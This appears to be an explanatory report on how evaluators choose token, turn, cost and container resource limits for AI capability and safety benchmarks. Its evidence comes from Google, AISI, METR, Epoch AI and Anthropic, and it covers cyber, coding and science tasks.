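Brown's posts were part of a dispute about Google's safety reporting. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announced a major upgrade to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer. It reported high scores on several benchmarks, including 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, but no safety results or inference budget. Nathan Calvin asked publicly whether he had missed the system card, the document in which a developer usually reports safety tests. Mowshowitz called the missing results unacceptable. By his account, Google first made a statement it had to correct, then said its safety framework did not require new tests for the upgrade, but that it had run some and would share them soon.

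Brown thought these critics were "missing the point", because the same gap exists for every model that a developer tests at modest budgets. He argued that if developers had measured what Gemini 3 Pro could do with a lot of inference, releasing Deep Think would probably have changed little for safety, apart from making a good scaffold easier to get. Mowshowitz replied that ease of access matters too. Much of the work of using more inference is figuring out how to do it, so a product that removes this work gives a malicious user a real increase in capability.

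Google's own documents support part of the complaint. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) covered an earlier version of this mode, so separate safety reporting for it had a precedent. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that the company reassesses a model if a later version has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The report does not settle whether running a model with more inference counts as a later version, which was the question in dispute.

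The documents do not support the stronger claim that Google failed to test the mode. When Google launched the Gemini 3 series, it said in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that safety testers would get Deep Think before subscribers. The results appeared in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which describes a full evaluation focused on Deep Think. (Mowshowitz reports that the upgraded mode runs Gemini 3.1 Pro, not the older Gemini 3 Pro.) Google concluded that the model had reached none of the company's critical capability levels, the points at which Google would expect a heightened risk of severe harm.

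After accounting for inference costs, Google found that Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode in the cyber tests. Even at high levels of inference, Deep Think showed no sign of greater capability. This is some evidence that more inference doesn't always make a model more dangerous. But the card doesn't give the budgets or score curves, so it's unclear what Google counts as a high level. Google also reports that Deep Think scored 1.27 on a benchmark of AI research tasks, while the older Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.04. Both the model and the mode changed, so the scores don't show how much the extra inference contributed.

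Google DeepMind used a nontrivial budget to test Gemini 3 Pro. It allowed between 10 and 200 attempts at each cyber challenge and counted a challenge as solved if at least one succeeded. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges but none of 13 newer ones that simulate complete attacks. This method is close to what Brown asks for, but the report gives one result for each set of challenges rather than a curve, so readers can't see whether more attempts would have solved any of the 13.

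### When inference replaces training

Some proposals for regulating AI limit training compute, on the assumption that it predicts how capable a model will be. MIRI's governance team has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a count of arithmetic operations) and require approval for those above 10²². In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay on the website of the research organisation Forethought, Ord examined what happens to such rules if developers scale up inference compute instead of training compute. A model below the training threshold might then be as capable as one above it.

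Fernando Ruiloba Portilla wrote the MIRI post during a fellowship there, and it doesn't necessarily reflect the institute's views. It estimates that compensating for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference, or 1.4 orders of magnitude more. The post's own figures for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, give a smaller factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. To reach 70%, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. Both factors fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of one to two orders of magnitude.

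The post describes Ord's worry as a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like one trained with 10²⁷. If a tenfold increase in training compute always matched a 25-fold increase in inference, closing that gap would take about 16,000 times as much inference. With a 14-fold increase, it would take about 3,000 times as much. According to the post, the ratio probably would not stay constant, because returns diminished in every release period and scores leveled off after a certain number of tokens. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any inference budget. The post concludes that training-compute thresholds remain useful but should allow for some gain from inference.

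This conclusion applies more narrowly than it seems to. The post relies mainly on question-and-answer benchmarks, and its token counts appear to be totals for a whole benchmark. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so 1.6 million tokens would be at most about 8,000 per question, while AISI gave its agents up to 50 million per attempt. A plateau at the smaller budget doesn't imply one at the larger. The post also leaves out repeated sampling, which raised AlphaCode's score from near zero to over 30%. Most of the post's training-compute figures for commercial models are estimates. To know whether a threshold still works, a regulator would need score curves for models just below it, on long agent tasks and with repeated attempts.

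### A limit tied to human cost

A score achieved on a high budget may be alarming in a security assessment but have little economic importance. If an AI system needs $1,000 to do what a person would do for $50, few employers will use it. An evaluator who wants to know whether AI can replace paid work can therefore set the spending limit for each task as a share of what a person would cost.

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, explains why total spending is a poor guide here. AI systems may spend more because they complete larger tasks, which would also cost more for people to do, or they may spend more relative to the human cost of the same task. He reserves the term "inference scaling" for the second kind of increase, which can't continue for long in ordinary use because the AI system eventually costs more than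 the person.

Suppose an engineer costs $100 an hour and an AI system completes one-hour tasks for $10. With each of the next two generations, spending per task rises eightfold. In one scenario, task length also rises eightfold each generation. In the other, it only doubles, which Greenblatt gives as an example of what might happen in fields where answers are easy to check.

| Generation | AI cost per task | Task length if it rises eightfold | Task length if it only doubles |
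|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10 | 1 hour (10% of human cost) | 1 hour (10%) |
| Second | $80 | 8 hours (10%) | 2 hours (40%) |
| Third | $640 | 64 hours (10%) | 4 hours (160%) |

Spending is the same in both scenarios. In the first, the third generation does a week and a half of work for a tenth of what the engineer costs. In the second, it costs more than the engineer. A limit of $10 per task would hide the progress in both scenarios, while a limit of 20% of human cost would show all of it in the first and none in the second.

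Greenblatt suspects that progress in 2025 mostly resembled the first scenario, with exceptions such as the systems that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is his judgement, and his charts use invented data to illustrate it. A reader commenting on the post suggests testing it by comparing how fast inference costs double with how fast time horizons double.

AISI's relation between tokens and human time, with the exponent of 0.7 used earlier, suggests a result between the two scenarios. If an AI system does a one-hour task for 10% of what a person would cost, and the price per token stays the same, an eight-hour task costs about 24% and a 40-hour task about 49%. The AI system would cost more than the person beyond around 215 hours, or more than five working weeks. These figures are rough because they depend heavily on the exponent and the starting 10%.

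Token budgets that sound enormous can cost little compared with an expert's time. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost, on average, about as much as six minutes of work by an expert paid $100 an hour, and the most expensive run cost less than 36 minutes of that work. A score at 50 million tokens is therefore relevant to ordinary users for tasks that take experts hours, provided the model does not need dozens of attempts for each success. The total cost per success includes the cost of failed attempts.

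The same standard appears in some safety thresholds. Google DeepMind defines one of its critical levels as the ability to automate the work of any of its AI research teams "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". Its cyber assessment measures how much a model reduces the cost of a serious attack, which explains why the Deep Think results took inference costs into account. But human cost is the wrong limit for an attacker who has money but can't hire experts, because they might pay ten times an expert's wage.

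Human cost is also hard to estimate. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC benchmarks, puts it at $0.30 to $0.60 per puzzle, assuming one to two minutes at median wages. But *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people average about 300 seconds per ARC-AGI-2 task, which comes to $1.50 at the same wage. GPT-5.2 Pro, at $15.72 per task, cost 26 to 52 times as much as a person by the survey's estimate, but about 10 times as much using the 300-second figure. If evaluators publish the wage and task time they used, readers can redo this calculation. For work that no person can do, there is no human cost, so the evaluator has to choose one of the other limits.

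The table below matches common purposes to these limits.

| Purpose of the score | Where to set the limit | What the evaluator has to ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing scaffolds, or following models over years | A fixed, modest number of tokens | The amount and the way of counting stay the same |
| Choosing a model for a product | The amount of money the buyer would spend per task | The tasks resemble the intended use, and prices are current |
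| Finding the most a model can do with a given scaffold | The plateau | Doubling the budget adds almost nothing |
| Deciding whether a model crosses a safety threshold | The most that a specified attacker could afford | The test includes good scaffolds and repeated attempts |
| Checking whether a training-compute threshold still works | The most that a developer or user could spend on inference | The tests include models just below the threshold and long agent tasks |
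| Judging whether AI can replace paid work | A share of the human cost of each task | The wage and task time are public, and failed attempts count as costs |

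## Setting the token and turn budget

Evaluators have to express each of these limits as a number of tokens or turns before running the test. A budget of 16,000 tokens is enough for some benchmarks, while 50 million is too few for others. Evaluators know this mainly from raising the limit on existing tasks and counting how many more the models solved.

### Cyber tasks at 50 million tokens and above

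In the experiment they published in March 2026, AISI and Irregular each used some of their own private cyber tasks to test models released before November 2025 and models released during that month. AISI limited each attempt to 50 million total tokens, Irregular set a limit of 1,000 turns, and both used some form of compaction.

Older and newer models both solved more tasks with the larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more from the largest budgets. A limit of 10 million tokens would have hidden every success on the roughly 8% of AISI's tasks that needed more.

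Single runs were affordable. They cost Irregular under $1 on easier challenges, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and close to $100 on a few. AISI's runs averaged about $10. Further gains quickly become expensive, though. If each doubling of the budget kept adding the same amount to the success rate, repeating the gain from 10 million to 50 million tokens would take 250 million tokens per attempt. AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to show the effect of a larger budget but too small to estimate success rates precisely.

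AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* used much longer tasks. It tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two cyber ranges of 32 and 7 steps, and scored them by the number of steps completed. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, with no plateau. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

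The 59% figure is almost certainly a relative gain. A gain of 59 percentage points on the 32-step range would be about 19 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens, so it would have averaged nearly 29 with 100 million, but the best single run by any model completed only 22. A relative gain of 59% would bring its average to about 15.6 steps, which is compatible with that maximum.

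Better models made more difference than bigger budgets. With 10 million tokens, the average on the longer range rose in 18 months from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. A benchmark with a fixed limit can therefore still measure a great deal of progress over several years.

### Raising the limit on other benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether larger budgets also help outside cyber security. They ran three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks, with one scaffold and one set of prompts. Each model attempted each task five times in each of two conditions. In one, the scaffold reported whether the model's answer was right, or how many points it had earned. In the other, the scaffold only confirmed that it had saved the answer. The team also reused AISI's results from two sets of cyber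 tests, which brought the total to seven benchmarks and twelve models.

The table shows how much the average score on the five other benchmarks rose between the usual budget and the raised one. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Tasks used | Usual budget, in total tokens | Raised budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
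| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The spreads on the first two benchmarks are almost as large as the gains, so an evaluator cannot reliably predict a particular model's gain from an average of 12 points. The FrontierMath result is also fragile because it rests on only 12 problems. Each problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain equals less than one and a half problems. The problems are public, and newer models may have been trained on some of them.

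For the two software benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate the usual token budget, because Terminal-Bench limits time and SWE-Bench Pro limits turns. They counted the tokens each of their own runs had used when it reached the published limit. Where this gave a range, they measured the gain from the upper end.

This choice makes the gain on Terminal-Bench look small. The upper end, 7.3 million tokens, corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours, the longest the benchmark allows for any task. The median limit is 15 minutes, so most tasks get far less than 7.3 million tokens, and raising their budget to 10 million could add much more than 1.3 points.

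AISI's later post reports a much larger improvement on the same two software benchmarks, about 25% when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. One million is close to the bottom of the usual range on Terminal-Bench and well below the top on SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the improvement therefore comes from moving within the range that evaluators already use. AISI describes its Terminal-Bench budget of 10 million tokens as ten times what public evaluations typically report because it is comparing with the lower end of the range. The budget is only 1.4 times the upper end.

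AISI doesn't state whether the 25% is relative or in percentage points, but its figure for Humanity's Last Exam suggests it is relative. The post reports a gain of about 22% on that benchmark as the budget rose from 1 million to 5 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found an average gain of 11.9 points over the wider range from 64,000 to 5 million, so the 22% can't be an average gain in points. If it is relative, the average score rose by about 7.5 points to its final 41.7%, which is consistent with the 11.9-point gain over the wider range.

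Average final scores on both benchmarks were about 66%, so if the software figure is also relative, it equals roughly 13 percentage points. Two laboratories could then test the same model, each with a budget considered usual, and get scores more than ten percentage points apart.

### How newer models use the budget

A newer model may use fewer tokens on familiar tasks or solve harder ones that need more, so an old limit can become too loose or too tight.

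McFadyen and colleagues estimated these changes separately, using the measures of reach, reliability and efficiency described earlier. For each benchmark, they regressed each measure on model release date and task difficulty. They scaled release dates from 0 for the oldest model to 1 for the newest, so the release-date coefficient is the estimated difference between those two models on a task of average difficulty. The table converts the published coefficients to percentage points and percentages.

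| Benchmark | Tasks within reach | Success rate on those tasks | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63.1 points | +60.5 points | No clear change |
| AISI cyber tasks | +48.8 points | +21.8 points | 75% fewer |
| Terminal-Bench | +24.8 points | +14.6 points | 33% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 points | +22.3 points | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +9.7 points | No clear change | 49% fewer |
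| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 points | +10.2 points | 19% fewer |

A token limit may need to rise even when models use fewer tokens per task. On AISI's cyber tasks, the newest model needed only about a quarter as many tokens for a task it could solve, but it could also solve many more tasks, particularly hard ones, on which agents had needed tens of millions of tokens.

In the score curves, newer models tended to start solving tasks at lower budgets on every benchmark. On the cyber tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, they also tended to gain more from each further tenfold increase in budget. The correlations with release date are weak for the starting point and stronger for the later gains, and most rest on only six models. Still, they give evaluators a reason to pilot a limit with the newest model available, because an older model may stop improving at a budget where the newer one still gains.

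### Why more tokens help on some tasks

AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. An agent that sees its program crash can look for the fault, but if it can't test its answer, it may use another million tokens without learning whether it's getting closer.

The two conditions in the study by McFadyen and colleagues partly test this explanation. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models had no tools, so they could not run anything to check an answer. The larger budget added 15.5 points when the scaffold gave feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when it did not.

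On the benchmarks where the models could run code, giving them the information had little effect on the gain from the larger budget. On FrontierMath, the gain was 11.9 points with the information and 11.4 without it. On Terminal-Bench, it was 1.2 points with the information and 1.3 without it. One would expect this if the models were already getting useful feedback from their tools.

HealthBench fits this pattern less well. The scaffold gave the models their score after every answer, yet the larger budget added only 0.5 points. Knowing that an answer is incomplete may not help a model that lacks the medical knowledge to complete it. McFadyen and colleagues also say that the scaffold may suit the benchmark badly, or that the grading model may be unable to recognise further improvement. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents can run code, also rose very little, though that comparison starts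 from a budget of 16 million tokens.

Feedback therefore seems to be important for using a large budget, but not sufficient. For a new benchmark in which agents can test their work, an evaluator should start with a pilot of at least 10 million tokens per attempt, and several times more if the tasks take people many hours. A smaller pilot may be enough for questions that a model answers from memory, but evaluators shouldn't assume so, given the result on Humanity's Last Exam.

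Having the scaffold reveal whether an answer is right suits some purposes better than others. A programmer often has tests that give the same information, but someone asking an expert-level question usually doesn't know the answer. The number of answers a model may submit also affects these results.

### Plateaus and very long runs in software

METR's results are the main contrast to the cyber evidence. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had used until then. The model generally used the tokens productively, but the effect was modest beyond 5 million. METR concluded from its curves that the models it had tested were unlikely to benefit from higher budgets.

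Some of those curves rise slightly at the end, as Ord had noticed in an earlier chart. METR attributes the rise to a reminder to submit work, which a model receives when it is about to run out of tokens.

METR got a similar result with Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming. The curve had not clearly levelled off at the original limit of 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million. The preliminary estimate of the model's time horizon barely changed.

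METR put the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at about 2 hours and 40 minutes. By the rough relation between tokens and human time used earlier, a task of that length takes about 7 million tokens. The model fails most longer tasks for reasons other than the token budget, so a plateau somewhere above 5 million tokens is about what one would expect. The plateau does not show that software tasks need only a few million tokens.

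Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* tests models on much longer software tasks. A model has to rebuild each of 25 existing programs, which range from small command-line utilities to interpreters for programming languages. It can't see the source code, but it can run the original program and read its documentation. Epoch AI also provides a tool that runs the model's version against visible tests, so the model gets feedback throughout the run. To solve a task, the model's program must produce exactly the right output on every test, including hidden ones.

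According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), many software benchmarks cap spending at around $1 to $10 per task. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild a bioinformatics toolkit called gotree, which Epoch believes would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. A $10 cap would have stopped the run after about 4% of that spending. The best versions passed all but one of 2,001 tests, which was not a full solution under Epoch's rule. One run on a larger program cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days.

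The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that when Epoch AI released the benchmark in June 2026, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. None solved any of the largest tasks. For the paper, Epoch allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt, except on the largest programs. Its leaderboard now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days, so the 19-day run would exceed the current time limit.

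These results show that agents can do useful work over very long runs, but not how much of the budget was necessary, because an agent that succeeded at $251 might succeed for less on another attempt. Some of the models may also have seen the original programs in training. Epoch found no sign of memorisation in its checks on several of the programs that models rebuilt, but it can't rule out that memorisation helped.

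MirrorCode also shows a problem with setting the budget in dollars. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1. The same dollar limit would therefore have been tighter for the newer OpenAI model and looser for the newer Anthropic model.

### Why a turn limit is not a token limit

Some leaderboards limit the number of turns, as Irregular did. Turns are easy to count, and a limit on them stops an agent that keeps repeating the same command. But later turns use more tokens than earlier ones, because the model rereads the whole conversation each time.

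McFadyen and colleagues estimated the size of this effect for SWE-Bench Pro. Published evaluations of that benchmark use limits between 50 and 250 turns. In the researchers' own runs, 50 turns corresponded to about 473,000 total tokens and 250 turns to about 16 million. Five times as many turns therefore took about 34 times as many tokens, and the average per turn rose from about 9,500 tokens to 64,000.

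Compaction eventually slows this growth. In that study, it began once the conversation exceeded 130,000 tokens. If the conversation then averages about 70,000 tokens, 1,000 turns take around 70 million tokens, and a limit of 50 million allows roughly 700 turns. A scaffold that summarises later would get fewer turns within the same limit.

Models also differ in how much they do in one turn. One may write a script that runs twenty tests, while another runs one test per turn. With a tight turn limit, the second model could fail even if both use the same number of tokens. An evaluator who limits both turns and tokens should therefore set the turn limit high enough that ordinary runs reach the token limit first.

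### Choosing a limit with cost per success

AISI and Irregular recommend looking at how the cost of a success changes with the limit. Irregular proposed the measure, called cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If C(B) is the average cost of an attempt under a limit of B tokens and S(B) is the success rate, then

cost per success = C(B) / S(B).

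When the token limit is very low, almost no attempts succeed, so the number of tokens used per success is high. This number falls as the limit rises and more attempts succeed. Eventually it rises again, because the extra tokens mostly go to agents that have made a fatal mistake or can't solve the problem. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks.

Failed runs can account for much of the token use because agents often keep trying. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the median failed run used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many output tokens as the median successful run with the same model and scaffold.

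Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts at a set of difficult tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt and a price of $0.20 per million tokens. An attempt ends as soon as it succeeds, and one that never succeeds uses its whole budget. The evaluator can work out from the records what lower limits would have cost. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Token limit | Successes in 100 attempts | Total cost | Cost per success | Cost of each additional success |
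|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 4 | $39.60 | $9.90 | $9.90 |
| 5 million | 16 | $93.60 | $5.85 | $4.50 |
| 10 million | 36 | $165.60 | $4.60 | $3.60 |
| 20 million | 46 | $281.60 | $6.12 | $11.60 |
| 50 million | 56 | $569.60 | $10.17 | $28.80 |

Of the five limits, 10 million tokens gives the lowest cost per success. A higher limit raises that cost because each additional success costs more than the average so far. Raising the limit to 20 million, for example, adds ten successes at $11.60 each, compared with an average of $4.60 up to that point.

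The model can do more than it does at the token budget with the lowest cost per success. It succeeds in 36% of attempts at 10 million tokens and 56% at 50 million, and the rate may still be rising. Repeated attempts at the smaller budget can't always make up the difference. If every successful attempt at a task takes 30 million tokens, no number of attempts at 10 million will solve it.

A buyer might reasonably stop at 10 million tokens, but an attacker may be willing to pay $28.80 for an additional success, so a safety test should use a larger budget. The table shows no plateau even at 50 million tokens, so a test meant to find one has no reason to stop there.

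The result also depends heavily on which tasks the evaluator includes. Suppose the evaluator adds 100 attempts at easy tasks, all of which succeed within 100,000 tokens. The lowest cost per success would then be about 40 cents, at 2 million tokens, even though the difficult tasks have not changed. Evaluators should therefore calculate cost per success on difficult tasks alone, as AISI and Irregular did.

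In practice, an evaluator can choose a limit as follows:

1. Take a sample of tasks that includes many of the hardest, and use the newest model available.
2. Run several attempts per task with a limit well above the expected one. For difficult cyber tasks, AISI suggests that this may mean tens of millions of tokens per attempt.
3. Record the tokens and money each run had used when it succeeded, or when it ended without success.
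4. Plot the success rate and the cost per success against the limit, with the limit on a logarithmic scale.
5. Find where the cost per success turns up. Stop there if the score is about economical use, and continue to the plateau or to the budget of the user in question if it's about capability.
6. Repeat the pilot when a new generation of models arrives or the scaffold changes.

A pilot that is too small can miss late successes. If agents solve 8% of tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, as in AISI's tests, a random sample of ten tasks has about a 43% chance of containing no such tasks. With 36 tasks, the chance falls to about 5%. Choosing hard tasks instead of sampling at random reduces the number needed.

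AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's measured capability has stopped rising as the budget grows. This test is stricter than finding the lowest cost per success, and it suits evaluations meant to establish what a model can do. It still requires some expensive runs, and AISI is also working on ways to predict their results from cheaper ones.

### Equal limits under different scaffolds

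A limit that suits one scaffold can be far too low for another. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models with three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark related to Terminal-Bench. They gave every run nearly the same instructions and a 15-minute limit.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus: tasks solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
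|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1.15 million | 46% | 1.55 million |

The success rates differ by at most 8 points, and with 50 tasks most of these differences could be due to chance. The reported token use differs about 40-fold. By these figures, an average attempt with Qwen used around 13,500 tokens in Goose and 574,000 in OpenCode. A limit of 100,000 tokens would hardly affect Goose but would stop many OpenCode runs. The evaluator might then conclude that OpenCode makes the model less capable.

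Differences in how the scaffolds count tokens may explain part of the 40-fold difference. Vats and Golev took a single total from Goose, but for the other two they added up the tokens the model read, wrote and reused. With Qwen, Goose averaged 18 turns per attempt, so its total is about 750 tokens per turn. That is very little for a model that rereads the conversation every turn, especially as Goose loads a list of the project's files at the start.

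One possible explanation is that Goose reported the final length of the conversation, not the sum over all turns. In that case, an average Goose attempt would have used at least 120,000 tokens, and the difference from OpenCode would be at most about fivefold. Vats and Golev consider the 40-fold ratio robust because it compares totals, but it is robust only if the totals measure the same thing. OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode, which they counted in the same way, differ by a factor of 1.4 with one model and 1.8 with the other.

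*SWE-Bench Pro V2* also found smaller differences. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a scaffold called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three scaffolds tested. The choice of scaffold hardly affected either model's accuracy. A third model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other two scaffolds. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the scaffold by multiplying every model's limit by the same factor.

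Some differences come from what a scaffold does before each action. METR's Triframe prompts one copy of the model for advice, several others to propose actions, and more copies to rate the proposals. The simpler ReAct scaffold prompts the model for one action and carries it out. With the same number of tokens, an agent in Triframe will usually take fewer actions, though they may be better ones. METR's preliminary results suggest that GPT-5 does better in Triframe and Opus 4.5 in ReAct, so neither scaffold is more efficient for every model.

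The interface to a model can affect how many tokens it needs. The interface METR used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could not return several proposals from one request, so the scaffold used more tokens per action. METR raised the token limit to 32 million because the limit for earlier models would have allowed this one fewer actions.

Turn limits are hard to compare across scaffolds because, as Vats and Golev point out, each scaffold defines a turn in its own way, and one turn may include several calls to the model. They limited Goose and OpenHands-SDK to 40 turns, but OpenCode offered no such setting. A 40-turn limit would have cut short 12% of OpenCode's runs with Qwen and 29% with MiniMax.

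An evaluator comparing models can avoid much of this by using the same scaffold for all of them and setting the limit above the point where each model's score levels off. Comparing scaffolds requires a separate pilot for each and token counts from the model provider's records, which are more likely than the scaffolds' own totals to use the same definitions. If a common limit is still necessary, money is usually a fairer unit than tokens for scaffolds that use the same model at the same prices, because providers often charge less for text that the model rereads.

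## Setting memory, processor, thread and time limits

Two laboratories can give an agent the same model, scaffold and token budget and still get different scores, because the score also depends on the computer the agent uses. The programs it installs and runs use memory and processor time, and many benchmarks also set a time limit. These settings changed the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 6 percentage points, although evaluators often treat them as technical details.

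### How a container enforces its limits

A container has two memory settings. The guaranteed allocation is the memory the host computer reserves for it in advance. The kill threshold is the amount of memory use at which the system shuts the container down, called an out-of-memory kill. A container that needs more than its guaranteed allocation can use the host's spare memory until it reaches the threshold.

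Suppose a task normally needs 3.5 GB of memory, but installing a library briefly takes 4.5 GB. With a guaranteed allocation of 4 GB and a kill threshold of 12 GB, the installation succeeds. If the evaluator sets both to 4 GB, the spike exceeds the kill threshold and the run ends.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends amounts of memory but does not specify how to enforce them. On its own cluster, Anthropic set both the guaranteed memory and the maximum to the recommended amount. The official leaderboard's hosting provider lets containers exceed their allocation temporarily. Anthropic's scores did not match the leaderboard's, even though both set-ups applied the recommended amounts.

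Evaluators can set a processor limit as an amount of processor time per period. *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents manage changing workloads, gives each container 400,000 microseconds of processor time in every 100,000 microseconds of real time, equivalent to four processors working constantly. A program with eight busy threads would use up its share halfway through each period, then wait for the next.

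*AOS-Bench* also shows that a stated limit may not be enforced. Its containers had a recorded memory limit of 8 GiB, but memory use sometimes exceeded it. The prompt tells the agent how much memory and how many processors it has, so an evaluator who changes the allocation must also change the prompt, or the agent will plan for the old allocation.

### Fewer accidental kills, then new strategies

Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks in each. The strictest setting used the recommended resources as both the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit.

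| Hard limit | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| 3 times the recommended amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

The main effect of raising the limit, up to three times the recommended amount, was to prevent accidental kills. Infrastructure errors fell by a statistically significant 3.7 percentage points (p < 0.001), but the score barely changed. Anthropic found that most runs that crashed under the strictest setting would have failed anyway.

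Above that point, the score rose faster than the errors fell. Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4. Even if every run saved from a crash had succeeded, this would explain only 1.6 points of the gain. Anthropic attributes the rest to strategies that work only with plenty of memory, such as installing large libraries or running extra programs and tests that use a lot of memory. Some of the almost 4-point gain could still be chance, since Anthropic gives a significance level for the full 6-point gain but not for this part.

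The task bn-fit-modify shows how a memory limit can favour one strategy over another. The agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a model of how variables depend on each other. Some models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data science. This works with generous memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs much less memory.

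Either strategy may be reasonable. Someone running agents on small, cheap machines has good reason to prefer the one that uses little memory, while a company with large servers may not care. Anthropic considers both worth testing, but if a benchmark reports a single score without the memory setting, readers can't tell which strategy it favoured.

The effect went in the same direction for other Anthropic models, but its size varied, so a change in memory could alter the ranking of two models. The experiment does not demonstrate such a reversal, and Anthropic has not rigorously tested models from other companies.

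The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each at several memory settings. The score rose steadily with memory, and at five times the baseline it was 1.54 percentage points higher, or about 35 more successes in 2,270 runs. Anthropic expected a smaller effect because SWE-bench tasks use fewer resources. It advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 percentage points unless the configurations are known to match.

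### Choosing the hard limit

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit for each task. An evaluator can choose them as follows:

1. Set the guaranteed allocation to the amount the task should need.
2. Run the benchmark with the hard limit at that amount, at several multiples of it and with no limit, keeping everything else the same.
3. Record infrastructure errors and successes separately for each setting.
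4. Choose a hard limit that removes most of the errors while the score stays within noise of the score at the strictest setting.

This is how Anthropic arrived at its ceiling of three times the recommended amount. It expects the right multiple to differ between benchmarks.

If the last step uses only a few runs, the noise is so large that almost any hard limit passes. Evaluators should decide beforehand how large a change in score they will accept, then do enough runs to detect a change of that size.

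The procedure also assumes that the evaluator wants to keep the resource pressure the benchmark's designers intended. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do without that pressure should choose the lowest limit that gives about the same score as no limit. In Anthropic's data, three times the recommended amount is too low by this standard, because removing the limit raised the score by almost 4 more points.

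### Terminal-Bench 4.0

Terminal-Bench's maintainers followed Anthropic's method when they revised the benchmark in August 2026, and the Anthropic study's author ran the calibration experiments. They first ran the tasks with a lot of headroom, then chose settings that did not affect the final scores. This procedure seems closer to the comparison with unlimited resources than to Anthropic's original rule.

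The revision addressed a problem in version 3.0, released a month earlier. According to Snorkel AI, a company that contributed to the benchmark, testing had shown that agents failed some tasks they were capable of doing because the budget was too small. The developers noticed the problem only when they looked at runs across the whole set of tasks.

Version 4.0 increased the processor and memory allowances and gave every task an eight-hour time limit. The maintainers report that the strongest models now rarely or never reach this limit. In version 2.0, whose tasks were easier, the median time limit was 15 minutes.

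The maintainers also removed eight of the 74 tasks. Two were saturated, meaning that every model in the latest generation of every model family solved them in all five attempts. Two others triggered refusals, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

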